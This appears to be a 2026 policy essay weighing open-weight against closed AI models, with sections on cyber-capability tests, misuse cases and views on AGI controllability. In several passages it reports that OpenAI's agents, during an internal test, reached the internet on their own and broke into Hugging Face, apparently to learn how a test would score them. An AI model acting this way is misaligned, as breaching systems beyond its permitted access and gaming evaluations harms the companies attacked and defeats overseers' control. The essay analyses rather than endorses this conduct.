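The gap between open and closed models may be wider than the general figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, more easily than for one they have never seen.

It's also unclear whether open-weight models are still catching up at hacking. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched a model from nearly seven months earlier. But closed models made one of their biggest jumps in April, and the institute warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would make a similar jump.

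A model only a few months behind the best can be much less capable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports British and American government tests of another Chinese model. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tests of turning a known software flaw into full control of a program, Kimi K3 never succeeded, while the best models succeeded in 20. Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so this result shows a danger mainly to small, poorly protected organisations.

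Defenders can use the lag to find and repair weaknesses with the best closed models before similar abilities become available to everyone. A large software company can do a lot in four to seven months, but a hospital with old computers may not be ready in time. The developer of a closed model can ban a user or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall copies of an open model once it is released, and users can remove its safeguards.

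### What misuse has come to light?

The best-known cases so far involved closed models, so closing a model doesn't prevent its misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for an espionage campaign, with AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. The attack on Hugging Face also came from closed models, though no person had ordered it.

But public records probably undercount the misuse of open-weight models, so these cases don't show that such models are safer. Anthropic could detect the spies because they were using its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, perhaps nobody would have found out which model they used.

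Tests give a better idea of what criminals could do. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers work in public, so an attacker can study a fix while most people are still running the old version. The experiment suggests that defenders will have to deliver fixes much faster.

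Alexander would still wait before banning open-weight models. He thinks governments rarely prepare for a disaster but react strongly after a small one. He expects that criminals with AI would cause billions of dollars in damage, and that governments would then act long before the internet collapsed. He expects biological attacks to follow a similar course, since most bioterrorists are incompetent and AI would make them slightly more effective before it made them vastly more so. He admits that such attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small attack might not come first as a warning.

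Waiting also means that a ban would come too late for the model that caused the disaster. Governments could stop companies from publishing the next one, but criminals would keep their copies. Alexander's approach is therefore reasonable for hacking, where people can repair the damage and improve their defences, but much riskier for biology, where a single mistake could kill a great many people.

He also takes the benefits seriously. An open-weight model is the only kind that belongs to its user, because no company can change it or take it away. In 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed a letter supporting open weights. Anthropic did not sign, but said it supported open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities.

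Supporters of openness can point to Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right, since a technology company with expert staff gains a lot from a free model, while an organisation without such staff mostly faces more attackers.

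The American early-access scheme reviews some closed models before release but reportedly doesn't cover open-weight ones, even though only open-weight releases are irreversible.

### Would ownership matter if nobody could control AGI?

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that AGI would take power from its owners, whereas a model that people can direct gives its owner power. Companies and countries race because each believes that intelligence brings power and thinks itself best suited to use it. If Aguirre is right, it makes little difference in the end whether AGI's owner is OpenAI, the US government or a public fund.

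Aguirre's argument depends on three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing those tasks well). Many existing systems are strong in one or two of them. A system that matched or exceeded the best people in all three could replace them entirely and would then improve itself. Aguirre considers a much more capable system "inherently uncontrollable", because people could neither understand it nor predict its actions. Alexander similarly wrote in 2015 that if a villain could really use a superintelligence, people should celebrate, since it would mean that someone had managed to control one.

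Aguirre's conclusion is stronger than his reasons support. People often control things they can't predict in detail. A president can't foresee every decision of a general who knows more about war, but can limit the general's money, weapons and authority. Such limits might also work on an AI system, though they work on generals partly because other people of similar ability watch the generals. It is not yet known whether people could watch a much more capable AI, perhaps with the help of weaker systems, and Aguirre's argument doesn't settle the question.

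Even if AGI were uncontrollable, control over its developers would matter before anyone built it. Somebody has to decide not to build it, and Aguirre wants governments to enforce that decision. Governments would measure and report the computing power behind large AI systems and set hard limits on how much developers could use to train and run them. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful. Weaker or more specialised systems would face lighter rules.

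Aguirre would still allow "tool AI" that lacks at least one of the properties, such as a highly capable medical system with little autonomy. Unlike Tegmark's definition, Aguirre's gives regulators something to test. But the limits would be hard to set, because customers pay for autonomy and users can often add it by connecting a model to other software.

In September 2026 Senator Sanders, who had proposed transferring half the companies' stock to public ownership, introduced a ban on superintelligence with Representative Greg Casar, according to *AI #185*. The two policies are compatible, because the public could own the systems that people can direct and ban the ones they can't. But a public fund that depended on AI profits would have a financial reason to oppose the ban.

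### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think both dangers are overstated. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. A new method first has to become a product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

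They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. A company would have to show that a system was reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, so a system that misunderstood its instructions would fail early. They therefore consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system works against its developer's intentions and does enormous harm, a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Further observations did this for an asteroid that astronomers had given a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth. That is a fair description of the risk, but it's also a reason to keep studying it, as astronomers did with the asteroid.

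Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on many defenders to counter misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, so training a model to refuse will either block honest users or fail to stop criminals. Email filters, secure browsers and checks on orders of dangerous biological material work whichever model the criminal uses. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own systems before criminals do.

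They also point out that the remedies conflict. Restricting AI to a few companies or officials might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power and make society dependent on them. Sharing AI widely would prevent that, but might release a system that nobody could stop. They choose wide access and resilience because they consider people abusing power much more likely than machines taking over.

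### Which of these forecasts does the evidence of 2026 test?

The attack on Hugging Face bears most directly on their claim that risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it. OpenAI's agents did damage during an internal test, before the company had sold the model to anyone. The agents also found their own way to the internet, rather than being given access because they had proved reliable.

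The attack also counts against a more specific prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor, that agents trained to maximise a score would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended real situations. They acknowledge that such systems sometimes cheat, like a boat in a racing game that circled endlessly to collect points. In the July attack, agents broke into a real company, apparently to learn how a test would score them.

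None of this shows that AI is close to escaping human control for good. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman said after the attack that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which machines start to exceed human understanding. But an article from the University of Sydney describes models that exploited security holes to pass a test, and attributes this to OpenAI's poor security management rather than an emerging superintelligence. If so, better engineering can fix the problem, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. OpenAI did fix many of the flaws, but it had missed weeks of warnings, so Narayanan and Kapoor seem too optimistic in expecting companies to control AI well because accidents are bad for business.

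Their forecast of slow economic change holds up better. Rapid progress on tests in 2026 doesn't refute it, because they argued that abilities and adoption move at different speeds, and one year is too short to judge a prediction about decades. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply from 2026, oliviahelens accepts that they may be right about the speed of change in the labour market. She objects that this is not the main question, and where loss of control is concerned she is right, since a system can break into computers long before most offices have learned to use it.

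Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance also doesn't cover military AI, which they explicitly left out of their analysis. The American armed forces relied on Claude in the Iran war within about two years of first adopting it, which is fairly quick for work where mistakes kill people. This doesn't contradict their argument, but militaries are the users who worry many people most.

They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is hard to test because researchers can't ethically try to talk people into seriously harming themselves. An experiment in which AI raised more money for charity than human fundraisers would not refute it, because people often give willingly.

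Cal Newport, another computer scientist, thinks superintelligence is a fantasy but still fears the race to build it. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning will care less about the damage they do on the way. A person can therefore want limits on the companies pursuing runaway AI without believing in it.

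The rules for sharing models can therefore differ from the rules for training them. A government could let companies publish most models but delay the release of those with dangerous hacking or biological skills until defenders have time to prepare. It could also require safety tests during the largest training runs, whether or not the developer plans to publish the model. Only the tests during training would have applied to the model that attacked Hugging Face.
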